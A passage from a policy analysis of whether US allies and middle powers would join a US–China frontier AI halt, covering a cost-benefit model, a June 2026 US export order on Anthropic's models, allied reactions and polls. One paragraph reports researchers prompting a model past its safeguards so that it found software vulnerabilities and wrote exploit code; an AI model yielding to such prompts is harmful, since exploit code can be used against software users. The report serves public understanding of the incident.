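The separate bargains depend on two guesses. The first is that they would bring R below 2, the point at which gains and losses are equal. R could easily rise past that point if Beijing insisted on sending its own inspectors to Japan. The second is that B would stay above 2.5, even though the ally now has no direct claim on China and must rely on Washington to enforce the deal.

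A cap on the two leading powers could make the single treaty viable, but might not be enough on its own. Suppose the cap raised B to 5, because China would also be restrained, cut R to 2, and reduced T to 2, because there would be no new models to share. Gains and costs would then both be 7, and the ally would be indifferent. Washington would have to offer something more, perhaps a firmer military guarantee, to persuade the ally to join.

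How much a state would lose by forgoing frontier AI matters just as much. A state with no AI industry might put this loss, C, at 2 instead of 5. With the other values unchanged, it would join even the single treaty, by a margin of 2. Refusals would therefore come mainly from countries with serious AI ambitions, which are the ones a halt most needs to include.

So far the ally has been able to count on its inducement. But a holder can take back access to its models, as Washington showed in June 2026. If the holder withdraws the inducement with probability p, its expected value is 3(1 − p). Under separate bargains with a US–China agreement, the ally then joins only if

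4 + 3(1 − p) > 5 + 0.5

which requires p to be below 0.5. Unconnected blocs are more demanding. With even a one-in-four chance of withdrawal, Washington would have to offer an inducement worth more than 5.3, where 4 was enough before.

The calculation assumes that the ally loses the whole inducement and still keeps its promise. If the ally could restart its own programme after losing access to the models, it could tolerate a higher risk of losing them. But restarting would take years if its researchers had left and its chips had aged, so a right to leave the agreement would be worth less than it seems.

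### What the inequality leaves out

The most serious omission is free-riding. If a US–China halt would go ahead without Japan, Japan would benefit whether or not it signed. B is then no reason to join, and the inducement alone must outweigh both costs. With the numbers above, even the separate bargains would fail, since 3 is less than 5.5. B counts in full only if the state's refusal would prevent the whole agreement. This might be true of the Netherlands, which could disrupt the control of chip-making equipment, but hardly of Portugal.

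MIRI's answer to free-riding is to penalize refusal, which the inequality does not account for. If the penalty for refusing the single treaty were greater than 1, the ally would sign. But Japan's penalty would have to come largely from Washington, its own protector, for declining to join a treaty with China. An American president could threaten this, but doing so would damage the trust needed to recruit allies.

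The inequality also leaves out how one state's decision affects another's. MIRI warns that reluctance could spread, because companies inside the agreement would fear competition from less careful companies outside it and would lobby their governments to stay out. If South Korea refused to join, Japan would lose more by forgoing frontier AI.

It also treats B as fixed, although B depends on how dangerous a government believes advanced AI to be. MIRI compares its agreement to wartime coalitions such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, rivals who joined against a greater danger. If Japan feared superintelligence as Britain feared Germany in 1941, B would outweigh every other term and Japan would sign almost any agreement. But Britain could see the German army, and MIRI concedes that one could reasonably object that the threat from AI is not clear. A government that sees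 only a modest risk has no such reason to accept Chinese inspectors.

The inequality covers only the third state's decision and assumes that the two leading powers have reached an agreement. A simulation gives a small reason to doubt that they would. *GPS-Bench* (2026) had language models play 13 actors in the dispute over the American chip export controls of 2022, including the two governments, major companies and swing states such as India. When the actors proposed and committed to joint projects, they formed 77 coalitions. None crossed the divide between the United States and China, even though companies on both sides, along with the EU and India, had converged on the same policy of adjusting the controls. The swing states joined the Western side. However, the models were arguing about chip sales, and nobody offered them a treaty that would have restrained both powers.

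Even a US–China agreement might not last as long as the sacrifice it requires of an ally. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause between two AI powers holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. As that time shortens, the two need closer monitoring, and the burden of monitoring can outweigh what either gains from cooperating. This happens sooner when the two are more alike, and a gap of seven months makes the United States and China fairly alike. Japan could spend several years outside frontier AI, lose its researchers, and then watch both powers resume training.

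## The case that many allies would accept neither holder's privilege

The forecasts described so far assume that an ally trusts Washington enough to risk an industry on its promises. Other writers think this overestimates the loyalty of *middle powers*, countries such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and France that have money and industry but cannot match the United States or China on their own.

These writers object to dependence on either power. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes "sovereign AI" strategies as a possible answer, because they let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. Some leaders make similar complaints about Washington. France's President Macron called the American order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Capacity's *AI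 bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*.

A government can object to dependence without wanting to build frontier AI. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, compares computing capacity to the essential supplies that a country secures for a crisis. She wants Europe to know who controls its computing power and what happens if it loses access, but says this "has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI". Finland might therefore give up frontier AI readily if it could rely on its supply of computing power.

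### Modular sovereignty

The Brookings paper *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) sets out a detailed strategy for reducing dependence. It accepts that no middle power can compete at every layer of AI, from minerals, energy and chips up to models and applications. It proposes *modular sovereignty*, in which middle powers would secure some control at the most important layers and manage their dependence at the others.

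They would pool whatever needs scale, including major training runs, computing clusters, testing, energy investment and some datasets. Each country would keep control of applications and of how its industries and public services use AI. Companies and universities would build on the shared base.

The author would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports, telecommunications and defence. Buyers in these fields care who operates a system and under whose law, so a trusted supplier can charge more than the cheapest one. Competing on price would fail, because China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

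Money is the plan's obvious weakness. The author estimates that it would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Public purchasing could close part of the gap, since EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed some of that spending to joint projects, companies could borrow against the orders.

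A two-holder agreement would allow much of this plan but could forbid the shared training runs. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and develops models for robots and other machines, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if a Rubin chip were no faster than the older H100, this cluster would take only about ten hours to reach the upper training threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. A specialised robot controller might qualify for an exemption, but the broader model that Noetra plans for around 2028 probably would not.

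### Chipmaking equipment and memory

The American AI industry depends on Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and on Japanese materials and production equipment. It also needs South Korean high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors fast enough to keep them from sitting idle.

Withholding memory would hurt sooner than withholding lithography machines, because every new AI processor needs new memory, while a chip factory can keep using the machines it has as long as someone services them. Neither measure would disable the chips already in American data centres. The US government also has some control over the machines, because its export rules cover certain ones that foreign companies make with American technology.

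The Brookings paper argues against middle powers using these positions to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they should avoid. It argues that mutual dependence should instead give everyone a reason not to cut anyone off.

The paper also rejects a break with Washington, for practical reasons. Noetra would run on American chips, and Japan has no substitute at that scale. The United States could respond even to a friendly coalition with licence conditions on processors, tighter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through its security relationships. Pax Silica also gives its members some protection against Chinese coercion. The paper therefore recommends working within Pax Silica where interests align and alongside it elsewhere. However, the language of the leaked State Department letter was broad enough to discourage independent projects too.

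The objections to the two powers are not equally strong. The author expects regulators to consider Chinese control of a critical system unacceptable at any price, but treats American companies as partners whose power needs a counterweight. Liu is more optimistic about what middle powers can do together. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues that they can gain influence through small partnerships built on complementary strengths, without pursuing independence they cannot achieve.

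### Pressing both powers into restraint

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, would use the leverage that the Brookings author would not. They propose a treaty among middle powers to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. Neither country would have to agree at the start.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued dangerous research, members would impose penalties agreed in advance, rising from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. They would act together so that no single member bore all the retaliation. In an extreme case, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim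 a right of self-defence.

The designers hope that each new member would make staying out a greater disadvantage. Eventually one superpower might join, which would isolate its rival and give that rival a strong reason to follow.

The population threshold would be hard to meet. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada produce more than a fifth of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. The treaty could not take effect without India or several other populous countries, which may care more about getting AI than about stopping it.

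In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht says the two organisations are honest about what such a strategy would take, including threats to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. But he thinks it would be impossible to sell, because it gives members no way to back down and rewards any member that defects. Washington could, for example, offer South Korea more chips and a firmer defence commitment in return for leaving. The coalition would then lose most of its control over memory chips, and the remaining members would have less reason to stay. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

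Leicht calls using semiconductor leverage "economically suicidal". But he thinks governments might try it if AI damaged their economies badly enough, and he sees that possibility as a danger to world stability.

A milder proposal relies on market access. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety think tank Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI developers and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he also calls for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. A country could adopt such rules without waiting for a treaty. If the country's market were as large as Europe's, a developer might change its models everywhere rather than build a separate product for it.

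Leicht doubts that this would work on American companies, which can ask their government to retaliate when a foreign rule burdens them. The pressure would also be uneven, because an American company excluded from Europe would lose paying customers, while a Chinese developer that gives its models away would have less to lose.

Other writers propose that middle powers build frontier AI themselves. An August 2026 memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that "bridge powers" pool computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive models. If they succeeded, they would have a much stronger claim to a seat in any agreement, but the agreement would also have to restrain another developer. Forethought, a research organisation, advises against trying because catching up with the United States looks very hard. It recommends that middle powers instead build factories, robots, batteries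 and semiconductors, which would be valuable to whoever has the most powerful AI.

### Rules without Washington and Beijing

Governments have been more cautious than these proposals, but in 2026 many signed AI texts that the two leading powers did not. In February, 35 of the 85 countries at a military AI summit in Spain endorsed 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The signatories included close American allies such as Canada, Germany, France, Britain and South Korea (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

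Other countries held back. About 60 had endorsed a vaguer text at an earlier summit, as had the United States. Delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty over US-European relations made some governments hesitant to sign this time. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. He named Russia and China as the countries moving fast.

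In July, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The EU had asked in April for a universal process that would avoid splitting AI rules into competing systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. Although its members mostly depend on American protection, the EU was objecting to rival blocs. The United States took part at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

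*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. One reason is that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel. A government with almost no computing power may see restraint as a way to keep it in that position. The dialogue will meet again in May 2027, but its current mandate ends with that session.

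Leaders made more specific demands at the UN General Assembly in September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, asks for mandatory testing before companies release models, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

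The list of signatories to the call published on 21 September has 20 countries and the European Commission. Eight of the countries are EU member states, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed, so the idea appeals to countries with very different ties to the two powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

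In November, Japan, France and Britain joined a different text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised common evaluation methods, early warning systems and ways for developers to shut models down. The declaration commits to less on institutions than the September call did, and offers only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized it as weak.

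These texts show that many allies want a say in AI rules and will sometimes act without Washington, but not that those allies would refuse a two-holder treaty. Germany gave up nothing by signing the September call, which contains no request that any state forgo frontier AI and no mention of American or Chinese privilege.

### How equal objection would change the choice

If an ally disliked both holders' privileges equally, it would have less reason to prefer a bloc. The earlier inequality included only the ally's loss from endorsing the rival, which was 3 under the single treaty. Suppose the ally instead loses 1.5 from endorsing each holder. The total is again 3, so the single treaty still falls short by 1.

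The separate bargain with Washington becomes less attractive. The ally now loses 1.5 by endorsing the United States and another 0.5 from seeing it recognise China. Gains and costs are both 7, so the earlier margin of 1.5 disappears. If the ally also saw a one-in-four chance that Washington would withdraw its inducement, it would refuse.

The single treaty would at least be easier to repair. Redrafting it cannot remove Japan's fear of Chinese military power, but negotiators could respond to an objection to privilege itself by giving other states votes on the governing council and replacing American and Chinese inspectors with an international staff. If these changes halved the objection to each holder, the ally would join by a margin of 0.5. But the two powers would have to give up much of their control, and Aguirre's institute reports that at the General Assembly Trump rejected any international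 scheme to govern AI.

Allies probably don object equally to the two powers' privileges, as the Brookings paper and Brekelmans's remarks suggest. Suppose Japan's objection to endorsing American privilege is 1 and its objection to endorsing China's is 3. The single treaty then fails by 2, which is worse than before, and the separate bargain passes by only 0.5. A mild dislike of American privilege, added to a strong dislike of China's, would make both designs harder for allies to accept.

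## Whether US allies accept the American lead and refuse China's

In June 2026 the US government barred its allies from two of the most capable AI models in the world for almost three weeks. The episode shows how allied governments behave when the US uses its lead against them, though it doesn't directly test a treaty, because no ally had promised to forgo frontier AI. The main evidence on whether they would refuse a Chinese lead is how they have reacted to the US–China talks and how they treat Chinese technology.

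### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

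Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an administration official who said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Anthropic would now need a licence to supply either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this passage. A foreign person here means any organisation incorporated outside the United States, or anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the country, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

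Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department didn't have to publish a rule or consult anyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied to all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

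It was also unclear whether anything had been exported, because a user abroad receives only answers from a model that stays in an American data centre. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside its export rules. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

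Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Many European politicians described this as Washington using a "kill switch" on Europe. Washington's directive did discriminate by nationality, but because of how Anthropic complied, Americans and foreigners alike lost access for the first two weeks.

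### No exemption for allies

Britain had a better claim to special treatment than most because its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. Downing Street spent the weekend after the order lobbying for a British exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that US officials indicated they were more likely to lift the order for the whole world than for particular allies.

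Other allies had only just gained access. On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) lists Japan's government and several Japanese financial institutions among them. The EU received an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

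The leaders of the G7, the group of seven wealthy democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme when they met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the scheme would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models, which they would use to build cyber defences against rivals such as China. The leaders disclosed few details.

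Lutnick's next letter, on 26 June, used the same phrase for something narrower. He dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5 and not for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". According to Chatham House, every organisation on it was American. A Japanese engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, while the Japanese government could not.

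On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the order. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5. The company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and it had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Washington settled the matter with the company, and British lobbying and European complaints did not visibly change the terms.

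### What allied governments said and what they changed

Complaints came from nearly every allied capital. Changes of policy were rarer, and several that ministers linked to the order had begun before it.

**Canada.** Prime Minister Mark Carney gave the mildest response. He said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it accepted the situation and did not "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). He already held that view, having called earlier in the year for a coalition of middle powers to share computing resources. Canada's new AI strategy, published shortly before the order, promises alliances with like-minded countries so that Canadians have a choice of AI tools.

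Canada's cyber defence agency had been using Anthropic's most advanced model through the company's trusted-partner programme. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that the United States would weaken both countries if it shut Canada out of frontier AI while relying on Canada for joint intelligence. He doesn't think Canada has a good option. In his view, aligning with the United States means losing regulatory independence, a middle-power approach could leave Canada a "middling power", and relying on Chinese AI is a "non-starter".

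The European Commission said that American measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was warmer at the G7, where she praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and argued that European access served both sides. The Commission's plan to strengthen European chips, cloud services and AI predated the order. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) dates the plan to earlier in June.

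Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments signed up to Pax Silica in the last full week of June, while the order was still in force. The EU still wanted American AI but was protecting its right to regulate it: on 1 July a Commission spokesman said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and added that European legislation was not up for negotiation.

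France reacted most sharply. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. On 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that civil servants would get a tool built on models from the French company Mistral. He also said that a French firm, ChapsVision, would replace the American company Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Bergen and Nussbaum quote him in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* as saying, "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners."

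This apparent change of policy probably reflects decisions that were already under way when the order gave Lecornu an occasion to announce them. He spoke four days after the order, and governments rarely choose an intelligence supplier that fast. Palantir replied that it had renewed its contract with the agency in late 2025 and that the contract remained fully in effect.

**Germany.** The strongest German reactions came from outside the federal government. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo economic research institute, said Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure and called for more data centres, chip factories and energy supply. The federal government's general position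 is milder. It appears to share a definition of digital sovereignty, described by DW, under which a country needs substantial abilities of its own in key technologies and a free choice of where to buy the rest. That would let Germany keep buying American models as long as it has alternatives.

**The United Kingdom.** British ministers were restrained in public. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation, and that American export decisions were not for her to discuss. She pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The rest was for a start-up fund. When ministers defended the fund in the Lords on 1 June, they said it was not meant to make Britain self-sufficient (Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026)).

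Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, asked the minister to fund a British model that he thought would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. She offered to raise it with her department. In July a parliamentary committee concluded that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology and that the government had no framework for technology partnerships, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

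Japan seems to have taken the episode as a lesson about cybersecurity. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a minor technology site, reports that a draft revision of Japan's national AI plan named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk and called for tests of frontier models and cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. If this is right, Japan was planning to work more closely with the companies whose models Washington had just withdrawn.

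### The tiered chip rule of 2025

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea, faced few restrictions. Most other countries faced national caps. The rule blocked almost all exports to China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes.

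The middle group included Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the EU. A data centre in Poland could therefore face a limit that one in Germany would not, even though both countries are in the European single market. In an Al Jazeera report that the Grenada Chronicle reposted, David Smith of the University of Sydney recalls "disquiet" among allies. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before most of it would have applied, and said the rule had "stifled American innovation".

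Repealing the rule freed Poland from its cap but also removed Japan's written place among the most trusted countries. The rule would have created an export category for models' trained parameters. According to Harvard Law Review, its repeal left the Commerce Department without that category in June 2026. Lutnick's letter then did not distinguish between a bank in London and one in Beijing.

Ranking countries in tiers offends those in the lower tiers, while an order without tiers gives the closest allies nothing for their loyalty. The G7's trusted-partners idea would bring tiers back, and a US-led restraint bloc would need something similar because it has to treat members better than non-members. Poland's position in 2025 suggests that the ranking would cause trouble inside the alliance well before the question of China came up.

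### Acceptance that depends on access

The allies' compliance in June proves little, because they could not use models that had been switched off. Their choices in matters where they could have refused are better evidence. European governments joined an American supply-chain grouping that month, though they did not have to. Britain asked for an exemption from American controls on who uses American models rather than questioning Washington's right to impose them, which conceded that Washington decides who gets access. Both choices count here as acceptance of the American privilege, even though the governments were angry at the time.

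The Commission's complaint about discrimination fits the same pattern. So does a remark by Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, which is not a US treaty ally. He told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Commission, Sharaf and Macron did not ask the United States to stop leading, and Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, according to Newsday (2026).

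The bloc view also requires allies to give up frontier AI of their own, and the order made that harder to ask of them. A Canadian or French minister who proposes forgoing a national model now has to explain what would happen if an American official sent another letter. In terms of the earlier inequality, the order raised C, the loss from forgoing frontier AI, and lowered the expected value of T, the inducement.

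It is hard to say how much the 19-day loss of the models weakens the inducement. If an ally valued access equally on every day of the year, losing it for 19 days would cut an inducement worth 3 by about 0.16, which is small compared with the margin of 1.5 by which the ally joined a separate bargain with Washington. But access to a model that finds software flaws is worth most during a cyberattack, and an ally has to plan for the chance that the next interruption comes during one or lasts for years.

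Allies' spending commitments so far suggest that they want insurance. Britain's £1.6 billion would not build a rival to Anthropic, and the minister did not say it would. Euronews (2026) reports that European governments are divided over how far to go, and how much to pay, to reduce their dependence. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments were moving towards joining Pax Silica and working with American suppliers where possible, and would then "build around what we can't." Cohere sells some of the alternatives, so he has a commercial interest in that forecast, but it matches what the governments did.

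Singapore, a close American partner without a defence treaty, gave the least enthusiastic answer. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in July that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity but account for a small share of demand, and that capable models were already available for most uses. It expected export controls and geopolitics to continue shaping access, and planned to keep several suppliers. A government that thinks this way would lose little by forgoing frontier AI and would concede little for a promise of access to another country's.

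A US-led bloc would therefore probably have to offer allies a better guarantee than they have now. Washington is unlikely to give up its power to withdraw a model it considers dangerous. It could more plausibly promise advance notice, or promise that allied users will lose access only when American users do. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recommends a dedicated transatlantic forum on frontier AI and predicts that similar conflicts will recur without one. Such a forum would have given the British government a point of contact before the letter was sent.

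### What allies object to in the US–China talks

The claim that allies refuse China's lead is harder to test because nobody has asked them to endorse it. The closest thing to a test is their reaction to the talks between Trump and Xi. The governments that disliked those talks had different reasons, which lead to different forecasts about a treaty.

An ally may object to being left out, in which case consultation or a seat in the negotiations would largely satisfy it. It may fear concessions at its expense, for example over Taiwan, and could sign if it received assurances on that subject. Or it may object to China having a privileged place at all, and refuse any text that grants one, however well Washington had consulted it and whatever else the text contained. The bloc view depends on this third objection. A careful negotiator could resolve the other two.

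After the May summit in Beijing, Japan was mostly concerned with Taiwan and with finding out what had been discussed. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke to Trump by phone while he was flying home. An official told the broadcaster NHK that Tokyo was anxious to learn what the two sides had said about Taiwan and about China's export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. In public, the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that US–China relations should contribute to international stability. *What did American allies make of Trump's trip to China* (Zhang and Ma 2026) reports these statements, and neither Takaichi nor Kihara complains in them that Trump had treated China as an equal.

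Japan had good reason not to insult either president that week, so Japanese officials may resent China's standing without saying so. But they were willing to let people know that they were worried about Taiwan, a sensitive subject in Beijing.

Officials in Brussels mainly feared being excluded. Decode39's *G2. Europe watches Trump-Xi pragmatism* describes officials who broadly supported a calmer relationship between the two powers but worried that Washington and Beijing would settle AI standards, supply chains and trade rules without them. Some also feared that Beijing would ask for concessions on Taiwan in return for help over Iran. European industry also worries that deals in which China buys more American goods can come at the expense of European exporters. Including Europe in the talks would address much of this. John Lee reports a similar worry in Canberra about how little it sees of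 Trump's dealings with Beijing.

South Korea had moved closer to Beijing before the summit. In January, President Lee Jae Myung announced a "full scale restoration of ties" with China, with new agreements on science and technology and the digital economy. Canada announced a "strategic partnership" with Beijing two weeks later. Britain's prime minister returned from a visit to China with £2.2 billion in export deals, and in February Germany agreed to strengthen its "comprehensive strategic partnership" with China through 17 cooperation agreements. Chatham House's *Trump's treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026) argues that American tariffs and threats to NATO pushed these governments towards Beijing.

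These agreements suggest that allies will sign some documents that dignify China. Two of the four governments used the language of strategic partnership, which Beijing values. But none of the four conceded that China may build something that they may not. A two-holder treaty would be harder for allies to accept than selling canola to a rival, but easier than licensing the rival's weapons laboratory.

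Open objections to China's standing come mostly from people outside government. The warnings about a G2 cited earlier came from Panda, a scholar; Rapp-Hooper, a former American official; and the Taipei Times. Among leaders, Macron came closest to objecting when he said at the G7 that democracies ultimately want to keep authoritarian regimes from getting advanced AI systems. Taken literally, that would rule out a treaty with China as a holder. He may also have been telling Trump that France was on his side and deserved access.

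At the same summit, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, said the G7 should aim to produce the second most capable AI in the world as well as the most capable. That would displace China from second place without challenging the American lead. His proposal clearly expresses the bloc view's premise about allies, though he again has an interest in the outcome, since he would like to build the second-best model himself.

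### Export controls and Chinese models

US allies are tougher on China in practice than in their public statements. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories at real cost to their own companies. When Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its controls in 2023, it required permission for exports to most of the world, with easier rules for a list of friendly countries. This gave Tokyo the practical effect it wanted without naming China or formally judging it.

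A government that holds China back without saying so can also tolerate a Chinese frontier programme without saying that it approves. Ratifying a two-holder treaty would require it to approve publicly. Japan would quite possibly refuse for this reason alone, even if its ministers have never publicly objected to China's standing.

American pressure also explains part of the cooperation, but Washington has been inconsistent. Chatham House notes that Trump approved sales of Nvidia chips to China despite national security concerns. If he can loosen controls for commercial reasons, the Dutch government may reasonably question how firm the allies' common position is. Allies have nonetheless kept joining groupings designed to reduce dependence on China. Japan and the United States co-chair one on critical minerals, and 52 other partners have joined its preferential trade and investment zone, which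 guarantees minimum prices.

Politicians and users treat Chinese models differently. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open-source models "for obvious reasons", and nobody in the debate asked him to state those reasons. In early 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app over data protection. These governments' worries about security and personal data would make them reluctant to accept an inducement from Beijing, but have little bearing on whether China should be allowed to build the models.

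Businesses care less about a model's country of origin, as the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter shows. The June order gave them another reason to consider Chinese models. When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same ones. In an open letter that Bracy describes, nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists put Chinese open models only months behind the best American ones and warned against taking good tools away from defenders.

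An ally shut out of American models could therefore have used a free Chinese one for some of the same work. None of the six governments announced that it would do so. France chose Mistral, Canada spoke of diversifying among friends, and Britain waited. This is the best evidence that allies refuse China's lead, because Washington was then at its least reliable.

By contrast, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, argued in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the American government's idea of digital sovereignty had come to resemble China's, in which the state asserts control over the technology. A government that saw the two powers as this similar would have less reason to accept one's lead and refuse the other's. French policy has not gone that far, and Macron's remark about authoritarian regimes suggests he still sees a difference.

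### Opinion polls

The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively, and published the results in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). It interviewed more than 28,000 adults outside the United States in the first four months of 2025. The median share who trusted the United States was 37%, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the EU.

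The United States leads China by ten points in trust, which is less than one would expect if publics followed their governments' alliances. In the typical country, fewer than half of adults trusted either power. That fits the view that many allies dislike both powers' privileges better than it fits a split into two camps. However, the 25 countries include Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria as well as Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, so the medians do not describe American allies alone.

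Pew's survey is even weaker evidence about China's friends, because it did not cover Pakistan, Russia or Iran. It can't show whether people there would reject an American lead as firmly as the bloc view implies. The interviews also took place more than a year before Lutnick's letter, and trust in the United States may have fallen since, at least in the countries that lost access.

Pew asked about regulating AI well, which is a different matter from being entitled to build it. Its interviewers also did not mention anything a treaty would involve, such as inspectors, chip supplies or the closure of a national AI project. Opinions about foreign powers often change once people learn what they would have to give up to act on them, and a government that wanted to sign a treaty would have months to make its case. Even firm distrust of China would not determine whether someone supports a treaty.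 Of two Japanese voters who both told Pew that they did not trust China, one might reject a treaty because it recognises a Chinese programme that she distrusts, and the other might support it because it sends inspectors into that programme.

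## What the US-led and China-led AI groupings ask of their members

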